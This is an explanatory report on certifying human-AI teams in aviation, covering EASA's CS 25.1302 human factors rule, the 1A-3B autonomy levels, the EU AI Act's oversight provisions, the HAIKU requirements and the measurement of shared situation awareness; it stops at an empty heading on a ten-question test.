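# Certifying Human-AI Teams in Safety-Critical Operations: Shared Situation Awareness, Operational Explainability and Human Error

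## What changes for human factors assurance when an AI joins the operating team?

Human factors assurance is the process of showing with evidence that people can operate a system safely in normal, abnormal and emergency conditions. In civil aviation it is part of certification, in which a manufacturer shows a public authority that a design meets published safety requirements before it enters service. In Europe that authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), whose remit includes aircraft, their equipment and air traffic control. Medicine, nuclear power and defence have their own processes, but aviation has the most detailed draft requirements for equipment that contains AI and shares tasks with its user.

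In human-AI teaming, the person is the end user, usually a pilot or an air traffic controller, and the AI-based system is one or more AI models together with the interface and the conventional software around them. In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2024), Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues call most AI in aviation so far "just more automation", because the pilot or controller stays in command and remains the main barrier against accidents. They expect that within a decade or so, AI systems will choose and carry out their own tasks and negotiate with the crew. Assurance methods were developed for older kinds of machine, so the main question is how far they apply to these new systems.

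### How a regulator approves equipment that people use

A certification requirement sets out what must be true of a design. A means of compliance is a method the regulator accepts for showing that the design meets the requirement, such as an analysis or a simulator trial. The applicant, the company seeking approval, proposes its methods early. An evaluation earns "certification credit" when the regulator agrees that it will count as evidence. Features receive more scrutiny when they are more novel, more complex or more tightly connected to other systems.

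The central human factors requirement for large aeroplanes is CS 25.1302, which EASA adopted in 2007. EASA publishes the rule and lengthy guidance on complying with it under the title *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, together with a neighbouring rule. The applicant must show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely perform the tasks its intended function requires. The equipment must give them the controls and information they need, in a clear form and as quickly as the task demands, and show them the effects of their actions. Its behaviour must be "predictable and unambiguous" wherever it matters to the operation, and the crew must be able to intervene. United States law has a matching rule, *§ 25.1302 Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew*, and EASA has since consulted on amendments to its own.

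The last paragraph of CS 25.1302 deals with error. EASA starts from the position that well-trained crews using well-designed equipment will still make mistakes, so the equipment must let them manage the ones that an applicant can reasonably expect in service. EASA accepts several ways of doing this:

- the crew can detect the error or recover from it;
- the effects are evident and the aircraft can still fly and land safely;
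- a guard, an interlock or a confirmation step discourages the error;
- the system's logic or its redundancy prevents the error from having any effect.

In that paragraph, "reasonably expected" covers errors that crews have already made with comparable equipment and those that general knowledge of human performance would predict. The rule assumes good faith, so a designer need not provide for sabotage or obvious disregard for safety, though a pilot who deliberately departs from a badly designed procedure may still be acting in good faith. The rule excludes errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand, which other rules cover. It applies only "to the extent practicable" because too many guards on an engine shutdown switch, for example, could prevent the crew from shutting down a burning engine in time.

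CS 25.1302 regulates equipment. Separate rules govern training, licensing and operating procedures, and EASA wants a balance among them. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that authorities used to accept error-prone designs on the promise that training would make up for them, and that this was often a mistake.

In air traffic control, by contrast, European regulation defines the "functional system" as a combination of procedures, people and equipment, so an approval covers the complete change, including staff. European air traffic projects commonly use an assessment process that already has teamwork and communication as one of its main headings, alongside human capabilities, the interface and the move into operation.

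### Situation awareness and the glass cockpit

Much of this apparatus exists because cockpits changed in the 1980s, when manufacturers replaced most dials with electronic screens and gave computers much of the work of navigating and holding a flight path. Pilots called the result the glass cockpit. EASA credits such technology with improving safety overall, but the early years included a series of accidents in which crews misunderstood what the automation was doing.

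One of them shows what human factors specialists mean by situation awareness. The American researcher Mica Endsley gave the term its standard definition in 1995, describing it as having three levels, which are perceiving what is present, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 descending towards Strasbourg hit a mountain ridge, and 87 of the 96 people aboard died. Investigators could not establish the cause for certain, but they thought it likely that the pilots had meant to select a descent angle of 3.3 degrees while the autopilot was in a mode where the same two digits meant 3,300 feet per minute, roughly four times as steep. Here, perception is seeing the digits and the small label that gives the mode. Comprehension is understanding that in this mode those digits command a very steep descent. Projection is realising that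 the aircraft will be lower than the ridge before passing it. A pilot who reads every digit correctly but misunderstands what they command will also misjudge where the aircraft is heading.

In 1994, the first officer of a China Airlines Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya accidentally triggered the go-around mode, which abandons a landing and climbs away. The crew pushed the nose down to continue the approach, while the autopilot worked against them by trimming the tail for a climb. The aircraft stalled, and 264 people died. Accidents like this led the American regulator to commission a study of crews and automation, published in 1996, and CS 25.1302 grew out of that work. The guidance for CS 25.1302 still refers to automated equipment whose behaviour depends on "mode transitions that are not well understood or expected by the flight crew".

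The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mostly with industrial control rooms in mind. She argued that designers automate because they regard the operator as unreliable, then leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, those tasks are watching the machine and taking over when it fails. People are poor at watching for rare events, and the skills they need for a takeover fade when the machine does the work every day. Better automation may therefore leave its operator less prepared to take over when it fails.

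Another of her points applies even more directly to AI. If a computer makes decisions faster than an operator can, and weighs more factors, the operator cannot check in real time whether its decisions are correct, and can judge only whether they look acceptable.

### The scale from 1A to 3B

EASA classifies AI-based systems by how decisions and actions are divided between the system and the user. The most commonly cited version of this classification is in EASA's March 2024 concept paper, which is guidance and not yet law. The paper defines authority as the ability to make decisions without the other party's approval.

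| Level | What the system does | End user's authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps gather or analyse information | Full | Predicting an aircraft's climb rate for a controller |
| 1B, assistance | Helps the user choose a course of action | Full | Suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot accepts or amends |
| 2A, cooperation | Implements decisions and actions under the user's direction | Full | Configuring the aircraft for an approach before landing |
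| 2B, collaboration | Takes some decisions itself and acts on them, under supervision | Partial | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts; the user overrides when safety or security requires it | Limited, upon alerting | A drone fleet whose supervisor ends one flight after an alert |
| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts with no user involved | None | A drone that completes its flight with nobody watching |

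EASA gives no example for Level 3B, so the last one is only an illustration. Products at Level 1B are already in development. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* described a Kairós Aeroespacial system that helps crews compare options and spot uncertainty during a decision. The company stresses that the pilot remains the decision-maker.

An applicant classifies a system once, by the highest capability it offers. The level then stays fixed, unlike on older scales of automation, where a system could move up and down during a flight. A virtual co-pilot that mostly reads out checklists is still a 2B system if it can ever renegotiate who does what. When in doubt, the applicant should assume the higher level. The applicant should also classify by the broad task that the user and the system perform together. Any computer performs thousands of small operations that nobody supervises,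 and counting those would put nearly every system at the top of the scale.

EASA is still revising the scheme. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) listed a new Level 0, for AI that processes information in the background without interacting directly with a user. The proposed third issue of the concept paper, which EASA released for comment in June 2026, extends the guidance to Level 3. According to an unsigned essay on that draft, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), EASA now reserves the phrase "human-AI teaming" for Level 2B, while the 2024 text also used it for 2A.

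### Why the step from 2A to 2B matters

At both levels 2A and 2B, the system can select an action and carry it out, while the user can override it and remains accountable. Even a 2A system may take a decision by itself, such as continuing an automatic landing at the height where a pilot must either land or climb away, so the ability to make decisions does not distinguish the two levels.

The line between 2A and 2B depends on what the user can check. At 2A, EASA expects the user to be able to cross-check every decision and intervene in every action. At 2B, the user can still intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions relatively independently while the two maintain a shared situation awareness. In effect, shared awareness replaces cross-checking. That is a demanding role for it, especially as EASA concedes that a machine has no situation awareness in the human sense, only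 a "situation representation" built from processed data. It is also unclear whether anyone can measure such sharing. Bainbridge's point about speed makes 2A look less secure than the table suggests, too. A pilot who has the controls needed to cross-check a decision, but only two seconds to do it, has full authority on paper but may be unable to use it in practice.

The other difference between levels 2A and 2B is how tasks are allocated. EASA distinguishes the allocation scheme, which is all the tasks that either party could hold, from the allocation pattern, which is who holds which task at a given moment. The scheme for a system that manages altitude might include the flaps, the thrust and the autopilot's reference altitude. Its pattern might cover only speed in the cruise, but flaps, thrust and attitude in the initial climb. The scheme is fixed at both levels. At 2A the designers also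 fix the patterns in advance, so a pilot can learn them in training, while at 2B the pilot and the system can agree to change the pattern in real time.

In EASA's example of a shared descent, the system manages speed, using the throttle and airbrakes, while the pilot manages attitude and trim. EASA's principle is that a task belongs to only one party at a time. If the system offers to take over the trim from an overloaded pilot, keeping to that principle means the pilot has to hear the offer, accept it, and remember a minute later having done so. In the Nagoya accident, two parties held the same task and worked against each other. At Level 2A, informative feedback is enough because there is nothing to negotiate. At Level 2B, EASA calls communication "paramount", and its virtual co-pilot uses natural language.

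In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), Barry Kirwan of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, also places the critical threshold between 2A and 2B, arguing that civil cockpits have nothing like 2B today. That threshold seems right for the assumption that the division of tasks is fixed, but some other assumptions of ordinary assurance become problematic at lower levels.

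### Which assumptions weaken

Predictability is the clearest case. In its guidance to CS 25.1302, EASA explains that a system's behaviour is predictable when the crew can retain enough about what it will do in foreseeable circumstances to operate it safely. A pilot can learn a conventional autopilot's finite list of modes, though not always well, but a machine-learning model has no such list. The 2024 concept paper covers only models that developers freeze before approval, so the system does not keep learning in service. But a model that always gives the same output for the same input can still surprise its user, because nobody can remember the boundary at which its output changes. This problem can arise at Level 1B, where the system only gives advice. At Level 2B, the system can also surprise the user because what it does next depends partly on what the user has just agreed to.

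The same guidance expects a crew to know what a system is doing and why, but not its internal logic, most of which is irrelevant to flying. With conventional equipment, the reason is usually simple, such as the aircraft levelling off because it has reached the selected altitude. Kirwan argues that no amount of theoretical training will let pilots follow an AI's reasoning, and that designers must therefore add a layer of explanation.

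The Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for control towers at single-runway airports, illustrates such a layer. It proposes the order in which aircraft use the runway. In one example from Kirwan and colleagues, an arriving aircraft flies faster than planned, the gap for a departure becomes too short, and the system moves the arrival ahead of the departure. The controller can ask to see this reason on the display. Even so, some participants in the first validation trial missed the arrows that marked a changed sequence. Although the assistant only makes suggestions, the controller now has to keep track of it as well as the traffic.

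A changing division of tasks causes a more practical difficulty. To comply with CS 25.1302, an applicant describes what the equipment is for and which tasks fall to the crew, in enough detail for the regulator to judge whether the equipment suits those tasks. EASA will not accept "enhance situation awareness" as a sufficient description of a new display. The evaluators then test the crew at those tasks. With 2B, the list of crew tasks can change from moment to moment. If either the crew or the AI could do each of ten tasks, there would be 1,024 possible patterns, not counting the handovers between them. A sensible designer would rule out most of these. Even then, the evaluation has to cover the changes from one pattern to another, which do not occur when the division is fixed.

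Judging what can be "reasonably expected in service" also depends on a record of service. Designers of a new altimeter can study decades of misreadings. There is hardly any such record for a system that negotiates, and *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* doubts that the traditional route of learning from incidents and accidents can keep up with AI. The precedent is the glass cockpit, and much of what the industry learned about it came from accidents.

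### Crew resource management as the model for teamwork

Aviation has a developed account of how two parties share a cockpit, but both parties are people. Crew resource management is training in communication, leadership, workload sharing and mutual monitoring. It came out of a NASA workshop in 1979, after accidents in which the aircraft and the crew's flying skills were largely sound. In one, at Portland in 1978, a United Airlines crew circled while dealing with a landing gear fault until the fuel ran out. The flight engineer had mentioned the fuel but had not pressed the point, and the captain had not taken it in.

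The habits that airlines now teach closely match what EASA wants from a 2B system. One pilot flies and the other monitors, and both always know who is doing which. They hand over control aloud, saying "you have control" and "I have control", so that no task is taken on by both pilots or by neither. Crew members brief each other on their intentions. A junior pilot who sees a problem must say so, and repeat it more firmly if nothing happens.

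The model also helps in thinking about partial authority, which is contentious among pilots. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reported that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, holds that human operators must remain "the sole decision-making authority". Read strictly, that rules out EASA's Level 2B. Yet captains delegate decisions to first officers on every flight and remain responsible for the outcome, and Level 2 similarly keeps accountability with the human. But the comparison doesn't provide a basis for delegating to an AI. A captain trusts a first officer who holds a licence, passes regular checks, has trained under the same procedures, and can usually tell when the captain has stopped listening.

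Crew resource management is also covered by aviation's training rules, not by CS 25.1302. An airline can retrain a first officer who never speaks up, but the same failing in a virtual co-pilot is a design fault that the applicant would have to find and fix before approval. At 2B, part of what airlines now secure through training and regular checks becomes a property of the equipment and needs a written requirement.

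## What do regulators require, and how firm are the rules?

Neither EASA nor the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has yet adopted a binding rule written for human-AI teams. A company seeking approval for a virtual co-pilot would face the ordinary human factors rules, a European law addressed mainly to aviation rulemakers, and several hundred pages of drafts and guidance.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | What it means for a human-AI team |
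|---|---|---|
| CS 25.1302 | In force since 2007 | Covers all equipment that a flight crew uses, with nothing specific to AI |
| EU AI Act, Article 108 | Law, applicable since 27 July 2026 | Tells the European Commission what to consider when it writes aviation rules on AI |
| EASA's first AI proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Comments closed in March 2026 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 |
| EASA's second AI proposal | Promised for 2026 | Would attach those specifications to the rules for each part of aviation |
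| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance since 6 March 2024 | Objectives for Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Extends the guidance to Level 3 |

### From concept paper to regulation

In European aviation, the European Parliament and the Council pass a basic regulation, and the European Commission adds detail in further binding acts. Below these, EASA issues specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance. A specification such as CS 25.1302 is not law by itself, but once EASA includes it in the requirements for a particular aircraft, the manufacturer must meet it or show that an alternative is equally safe.

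The concept papers rank below all of these. Issue 02, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, is not binding. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* quotes EASA's warning that the 2026 draft "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance".

The papers still matter to an applicant. When a design has a novel feature that the existing specifications don't cover, EASA can write a special condition for that one product, and its published objectives are the obvious place to start. Issue 02 is also the basis for the future rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the rulemaking task, sets out EASA's plan to write a general framework first, then the means of compliance, and then the changes to each area of aviation. It lists 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, along with all the related certification specifications.

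The general framework is NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment that EASA published on 10 November 2025. It sets out the "detailed specifications" that EASA proposes in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The same specifications would apply in cockpits and control towers. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported a three-month consultation, but comments did not close until March, and AVweb found in September that EASA had not yet published its replies.

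Like the 2024 concept paper, the proposal rules out learning in service, and developers must introduce any retrained model through a documented change. EASA told Halldale that the proposal also deliberately limits how critical an AI system may be at first. This limit could matter a great deal for teaming, because a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew is among the most critical equipment in a cockpit. The framework could therefore cover Level 2B in principle and still exclude EASA's own example of it.

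The clearest change to the human factors objectives since Issue 02 is the addition of over-reliance, which was previously among the ethics objectives. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation that EASA's representative in Southeast Asia gave during the consultation, shows this move. An applicant might satisfy an ethics objective with a written assessment, but a human factors objective usually calls for evidence from people using the equipment.

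The vocabulary is less settled. EASA apparently narrowed "human-AI teaming" to Level 2B after announcing the 2025 proposal, so the supplier of a 2A system would need to check which meaning each requirement uses.

EASA's proposed Issue 03, published on 3 June 2026, also adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. Level 3 systems now have draft objectives but no proposed rule, because the rulemaking task builds on Issue 02.

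The second proposal matters most for how firm the rules become, because it would link the general specifications to regulations that already bind manufacturers, airlines and air traffic providers. It had not appeared by September 2026. EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) gives an idea of the usual pace. For a change allowing aeroplanes to carry a newer collision avoidance system, EASA published its proposal in May 2023 and sent its opinion to the Commission in June 2024, and the Commission's regulation followed in March 2025. At that pace, an AI proposal published at the end of 2026 would become law in about October 2028, but it will probably take longer because the package affects 17 sets of rules.

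Approvals may take even longer. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA expects no Level 2 or 3A system to be approved before 2035.

### What the AI Act asks of aviation

The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems. Article 14 deals with human oversight. A provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

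- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output in place of checking other evidence;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Most of Article 14's requirements resemble those in CS 25.1302, but the two differ on error. Article 14 requires the provider to help the overseer stay aware of a bias. CS 25.1302 is stricter because it requires equipment to make errors manageable, and people who know about a bias can still fall for it.

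EASA's Level 2B appears compatible with Article 14 because the user can intervene in every action. Level 3B is harder to reconcile with it because, if no user takes part in the operation, it is not obvious who would press the stop button.

However, Article 14 does not directly bind makers of cockpit equipment. Annex I of the Act divides regulated products into two sections. Products in Section A, such as medical devices, must meet the high-risk requirements directly. Only a few of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirmed this arrangement. The aviation entry in Section B covers only uncrewed aircraft, and the Act affects the rest of aviation through Article 108.

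*Article 108* inserts a paragraph into six articles of the basic aviation regulation. Under that paragraph, the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the Commission adopts rules on AI systems that are safety components. The six articles cover airworthiness, air traffic management and drones. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* lists seven more articles, added by the 2026 regulation, that extend the duty to aircrew, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. Lawmakers called this a technical correction, but it is useful for human-AI teams because they depend on licensing and training as well as equipment, and the original list left out the crew.

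"Taken into account" is a fairly loose obligation. The same 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B on stricter terms than those for aviation. For machinery, the Commission must write rules in which the relevant high-risk requirements "are reflected", and those rules must apply by 2 August 2028. Aviation has no deadline. According to the recital, the explanatory text at the front of the law, the Commission should respect the sector's technical features and leave its approval bodies in charge. The Commission could therefore depart from parts of Article 14 if it had good reasons specific to aviation.

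The European Union also postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. These duties do not directly bind suppliers of cockpit equipment.

Another amendment, which narrows the term "safety component", could matter more than the dates, because the duty in Article 108 concerns only safety components. According to the recital, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience don't qualify. Suppliers therefore have some reason to describe their products as conveniences, and the supplier of an assistant that takes routine work off a controller might argue that it isn't a safety component. That argument would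 be weak for equipment whose failure endangers people, which the original definition also covered, and EASA can regulate aviation equipment however it is classified under the AI Act.

### Does the Act rule out large language models?

In *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan states that the AI Act currently rules out large language models in safety-critical systems because they sometimes produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. If that were right, it would matter a lot at Level 2B, where EASA's example is a virtual co-pilot that converses in natural language.

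The EU AI Act does not ban any type of model. Article 5 prohibits particular practices, such as social scoring, and Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and robust. A product built on a language model might fail that requirement, but the finding would depend on evidence about that product, and one with a better-behaved model could pass.

The 2026 amendments make it clearer that the Act does not ban generative or agentic AI from every high-risk use. A new annex lists the types of AI that independent assessment bodies can seek authorisation to examine under the high-risk rules. One entry covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models, and another mentions "Agentic AI". Lawmakers would have little reason to set up these assessments if the technology were banned from all high-risk uses. The annex does not govern aviation approvals, but Kirwan's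 claim was about the Act as a whole.

EASA does not treat language models as forbidden either. Waller lists them among the kinds of AI that need guidance, and the agency put them on the programme of its AI conference in September 2026. Kirwan's practical conclusion may still hold for now, because EASA has no settled method for showing that a language model's behaviour is predictable enough for a critical cockpit task, and its first proposal limits how critical the task can be. But regulators can settle on a method and change that limit without amending the AI Act.

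### The FAA and regulators outside aviation

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan and creates no requirements. The agency intends to work within existing aviation rules, start with lower-risk uses and rely on industry standards where it can. The roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in service. It has no counterpart to EASA's detailed objectives for cooperation and collaboration, so an American applicant would mostly work from the US version of 25.1302.

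The FAA was in the group that helped develop EASA's proposal, alongside Boeing, Thales, Amazon and the training company CAE, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Its involvement makes an outright clash between the two agencies less likely, but doesn't commit the FAA to anything.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews nuclear control rooms using NUREG-0711, a model whose twelve elements include the division of functions between people and machines, staffing, procedures, training and monitoring after start-up. European cockpit certification is narrower and leaves several of these to separate rules. The broader review seems a better fit for an AI teammate, whose safety depends partly on what its users have learned to expect from it.

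The commission's guidance on AI itself is at an early stage. Its strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 uses its own scale, on which "collaboration" means that a person makes decisions with the machine's help. This level is close to EASA's Level 1B. At EASA's "collaboration" level, 2B, the machine makes some of the decisions. A supplier selling to both industries could therefore use the same word for two quite different divisions of authority.

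Medical regulators were early to assess the human and the AI as one unit. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British authorities published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices, one of which focuses on the performance of the human-AI team, not just the model. The principles are not binding. American law has since made model updates easier by letting manufacturers get a defined set of future changes approved in advance.

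In Europe, medical devices remain in Section A, so many of their makers will have to meet Article 14 directly from August 2028. The Commission may relax individual requirements where medical law already gives equal protection, and must specify those cases by August 2027. Human oversight is therefore likely to be a firmer legal requirement for a hospital's diagnostic AI than for a cockpit assistant, even though aviation has much more detailed drafts on how people and AI should work together.

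### Is an AI a teammate?

Regulators also disagree about how to describe AI. EASA writes of teaming, collaboration and negotiation, yet it chose the term "situation representation" to avoid personifying the machine. The FAA made avoiding personification a guiding principle of its roadmap. It wants engineers to treat AI as a tool for which the people and organisations that design and use it are responsible. The European Cockpit Association objects to AI decision-making and told Halldale that the wording of rules should not even appear to grant AI limited operational authority.

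By contrast, CORDIS's *Safe automation and human factors in aviation*, a call for EU-funded research projects, describes a future "Digital Assistant" as a team member that earns the trust of operators and the flying public.

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues held machines to the standard of human teamwork, which machines mostly fail to meet. A good team member is predictable, can take direction, and works to maintain a shared understanding with the others. Designers can turn each of these qualities into a requirement. The US National Academies took a similar view in *Human-AI Teaming* (2021), but insisted that a human should be in charge.

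Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007) that robots lack the mental qualities on which trust between team members depends. Ben Shneiderman's objection to the teammate metaphor, in *Human-Centered AI* (2022), is more practical. He thinks designers who set out to build a teammate tend to imitate people and neglect what machines do better. He also thinks the metaphor blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong, and he would prefer powerful tools under human control.

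It is hard to describe AI consistently, even within one paper. Kirwan describes future assistants that can have "intent" and form goals, but insists that today's systems contain no understanding, mind or thought. He warns that people using an advanced language model easily feel they are talking to a person, and that this can matter in safety-critical work.

Calling an AI system a team member does not ensure that the operator keeps control. In a case study for the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a working group lists a "non-human" team member that gives decision support to a drone operator. The drone can track a target and steer the final approach. In the scenario, the operator confirms an armoured vehicle as the target, then loses the video link while the drone is still several hundred metres away from it. Nobody can then abort the attack, and she learns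 the result only because a colleague is watching through another aircraft. The working group proposes setting the rules of engagement and the recovery actions beforehand. That is sensible, but it is how one prepares a weapon for release, and the non-human team member doesn't help her regain control.

The question of whether teamwork is a useful source of requirements has been confused with the question of how the word "teammate" affects the people who hear it. Teamwork is clearly a useful source, because someone has to specify how a pilot and a system hand over tasks, whether the specification calls the system a colleague or a tool. But a pilot who thinks of the system as a colleague may expect it to notice what a human colleague would, such as confusion or fatigue, even though its designers gave it no means of doing so. Regulators could draw on the study of teams when they write requirements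 and still keep the word "teammate" out of manuals and training.

### The HAIKU requirements

The most detailed attempt to set requirements for human-AI teamwork comes from HAIKU, an EU-funded research project. Kirwan's paper presents the project's 165 human factors requirements in eight areas, which range from human-centred design to organisational readiness. He first worked out what kinds of AI to expect, then reviewed seven decades of human factors research for ideas that still apply, and rewrote those ideas as requirements that designers could use and that could be verified with evidence.

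Only 51 of HAIKU's 165 requirements also appear in EASA's guidance, partly because the two have different purposes. A regulator decides whether a product is safe enough to approve, while HAIKU aimed to help designers build a good one. Its requirements therefore cover staff competence, well-being and how an organisation prepares for the system. Kirwan argues for including these because they can affect whether people accept the AI and whether they catch its mistakes. Many of these requirements would be awkward to impose on an equipment manufacturer, which does not control an airline's rosters or staffing.

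The project team tried the set on three prototypes:

- One helps a single pilot recover from being startled by a sudden event, which can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. It directs the pilot to the instruments that matter, and the pilot stays in charge.
- Another helps a crew choose a new destination when weather or a closure rules out the planned airport. It weighs fuel, distance, runway length and passengers' connections, and the crew can negotiate with it.
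- A third does repetitive work for a controller who runs a tower remotely. It can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them.

For one of the cockpit assistants, the exercise raised 27 issues. Finding them at the prototype stage is useful because the team can still easily change a display or a division of tasks. Kirwan also reports that the set worked for designs with different levels of maturity and autonomy, and that the design teams found it acceptable.

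These results are weaker as evidence of safety. HAIKU tested whether the requirements produced new insights that convinced the project teams, and the same project had written the requirements and developed the prototypes. No second group reviewed the same assistant using only EASA's objectives, or only CS 25.1302, so it is unclear how many of the 27 issues could be found only with the longer list. An applicant could still offer the HAIKU requirements to EASA as part of its proposed means of compliance, but it would have to supply that comparison, or some other evidence, itself.

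## Can a human and an AI share awareness of a situation?

At Level 2B, shared situation awareness replaces some of the user's cross-checking, so an applicant must specify what the user and the system share and provide evidence that they share it. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, from the HAIKU project, places 44 of its 165 requirements under "sense-making", and 12 of those deal only with shared awareness.

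### What EASA asks of the system

EASA's 2024 concept paper sets three objectives on awareness for Level 2B systems. The first, HF-01, requires the system to build its own situation representation by collecting data about the environment, the equipment and the end user, and processing them to extrapolate to the near future. These steps roughly follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness.

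HF-01 is demanding because it applies to every pattern of task allocation that the design permits. For each pattern, the applicant must give the system the relevant parameters over a long enough period to build an accurate representation, and enough computing power to process them in time. For example, a system that handles only speed in the cruise but may take over the trim during a descent needs a recent history of the trim before it does so.

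HF-02 requires the system to reinforce the user's own awareness. EASA thinks users will naturally turn to the system to check their understanding of the situation, because it expects a computer to monitor more parameters than a person can, and faster. The system should choose what to present based on the phase of the operation and the user's current tasks and requests. It could present this information in conversation or on a display, and its explanations can also add to the user's awareness.

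HF-03 requires the system to "enable and support a shared situation awareness". EASA describes this as a "collective understanding and perception of a situation", which human and machine reach by gathering, exchanging and interpreting information. The shared awareness must also reflect that of the end user, and the system must be able to modify its own understanding of the situation when the user asks.

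HF-03 does not specify how much awareness the human and the AI must share, or which items it must cover. The research literature gives two main answers, which lead to different tests.

### Overlapping pictures or divided ones

Endsley defines shared situation awareness as the degree to which team members have the same picture of the information their jobs have in common. A captain and a first officer have different tasks, but both need to know certain things, such as the altitude the controller has cleared them to. They don't need to share everything. If the first officer is working through a checklist, the captain needs to know only that it is under way and whether it has turned up a problem.

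Neville Stanton, Paul Salmon and colleagues proposed a rival account in 2006, called distributed situation awareness, in which awareness is a property of the whole system of people and equipment. Each part holds some of the information, and the parts pass it to one another as the work requires. The parts' pictures of the situation have to be compatible but may be quite different. A pilot thinks of another aircraft as something to stay clear of, while the controller thinks of it as fourth in a sequence of nine, and both can be right.

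The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described an example in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995). Before landing, the crew looks up the speeds at which to extend the flaps and sets small movable markers, called bugs, around the airspeed dial. The pilots can then check the needle against the bugs without having to remember the numbers. The cockpit as a whole holds the speeds, even though a pilot questioned at that moment might get one wrong.

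Endsley has objected that a dial or a database contains information without being aware of anything. The Strasbourg accident supports her. The cockpit displayed the active descent mode correctly, but this information did no good if neither pilot understood it. Stanton and Salmon would ask why the equipment used nearly the same digits for two very different descents. They made a similar argument about Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew failed to recover from a stall. In their view, it was a mistake to say that the pilots had lost awareness, because the pilots, the automation and the displays had lost it together. This view has some appeal for certification because the equipment is the part that a manufacturer can change.

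Pham, Ali and colleagues take this further in *Human-AI Hybrid Paradigm for Collaborative Air Traffic Management Systems*. They propose treating the controller and the AI as one unit, whose members communicate to maintain shared awareness and change roles as the situation changes. They contrast this with teaming, in which each party has its own part of the work. They still want the controller to keep final authority, and they warn that a controller who takes back control needs time to re-establish awareness.

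That warning points to a practical weakness of the distributed account. When the AI fails, the team loses the AI's share of the awareness. A pilot who has left the fuel to the system for two hours lacks a current picture of the fuel state when the system fails. An approval can therefore use the two theories for different purposes. The distributed account is better for describing who holds which information in normal operation, and Endsley's is better for listing what the pilot must personally know, including whatever a takeover would require.

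### Stopping the simulation and asking

Kirwan describes the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in the late 1980s, as the principal method of measuring awareness. Researchers first analyse the job to establish what the operator needs to know, then turn the results into questions at each of Endsley's three levels of awareness. They stop a simulated flight at a moment the pilot cannot predict, blank the displays and ask some of the questions. They score the answers against the simulator's record, usually allowing a margin on quantities such as altitude. Each stop samples only one moment, so they repeat the exercise several times.

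Endsley herself tested whether the interruptions change what they are meant to measure. She found no clear effect on how pilots then flew, and pilots could still answer several minutes into a stop. A stronger criticism is that the method tests memory. A pilot would lose marks for not remembering a flap speed that a marker on the dial already showed. Some researchers therefore leave the displays on and time the answers, because they expect a pilot who knows where to look to answer quickly. Asking pilots to rate their own awareness is easier than either method, but pilots who don't realize they have missed something have no reason to give a lower rating.

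When the team includes an AI, researchers can find its answers to the same questions by reading its stored data at the moment of the stop. This works only if the system is designed to store explicit answers. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands might reliably avoid other aircraft without storing anything that could be read as "aircraft ahead, two miles". HF-01 in effect pushes designers towards keeping an explicit record.

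EASA asks for this kind of comparison in HF-27, an objective on managing errors. The applicant has to demonstrate in user trials that the system's representation is "representative of the situation awareness of the end user", but EASA specifies neither a method nor a pass mark. The objective also covers Level 2A, so the supplier of a 2A system should expect to run the comparison too, even though EASA says that cooperation does not imply a shared vision.

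### A test with ten questions

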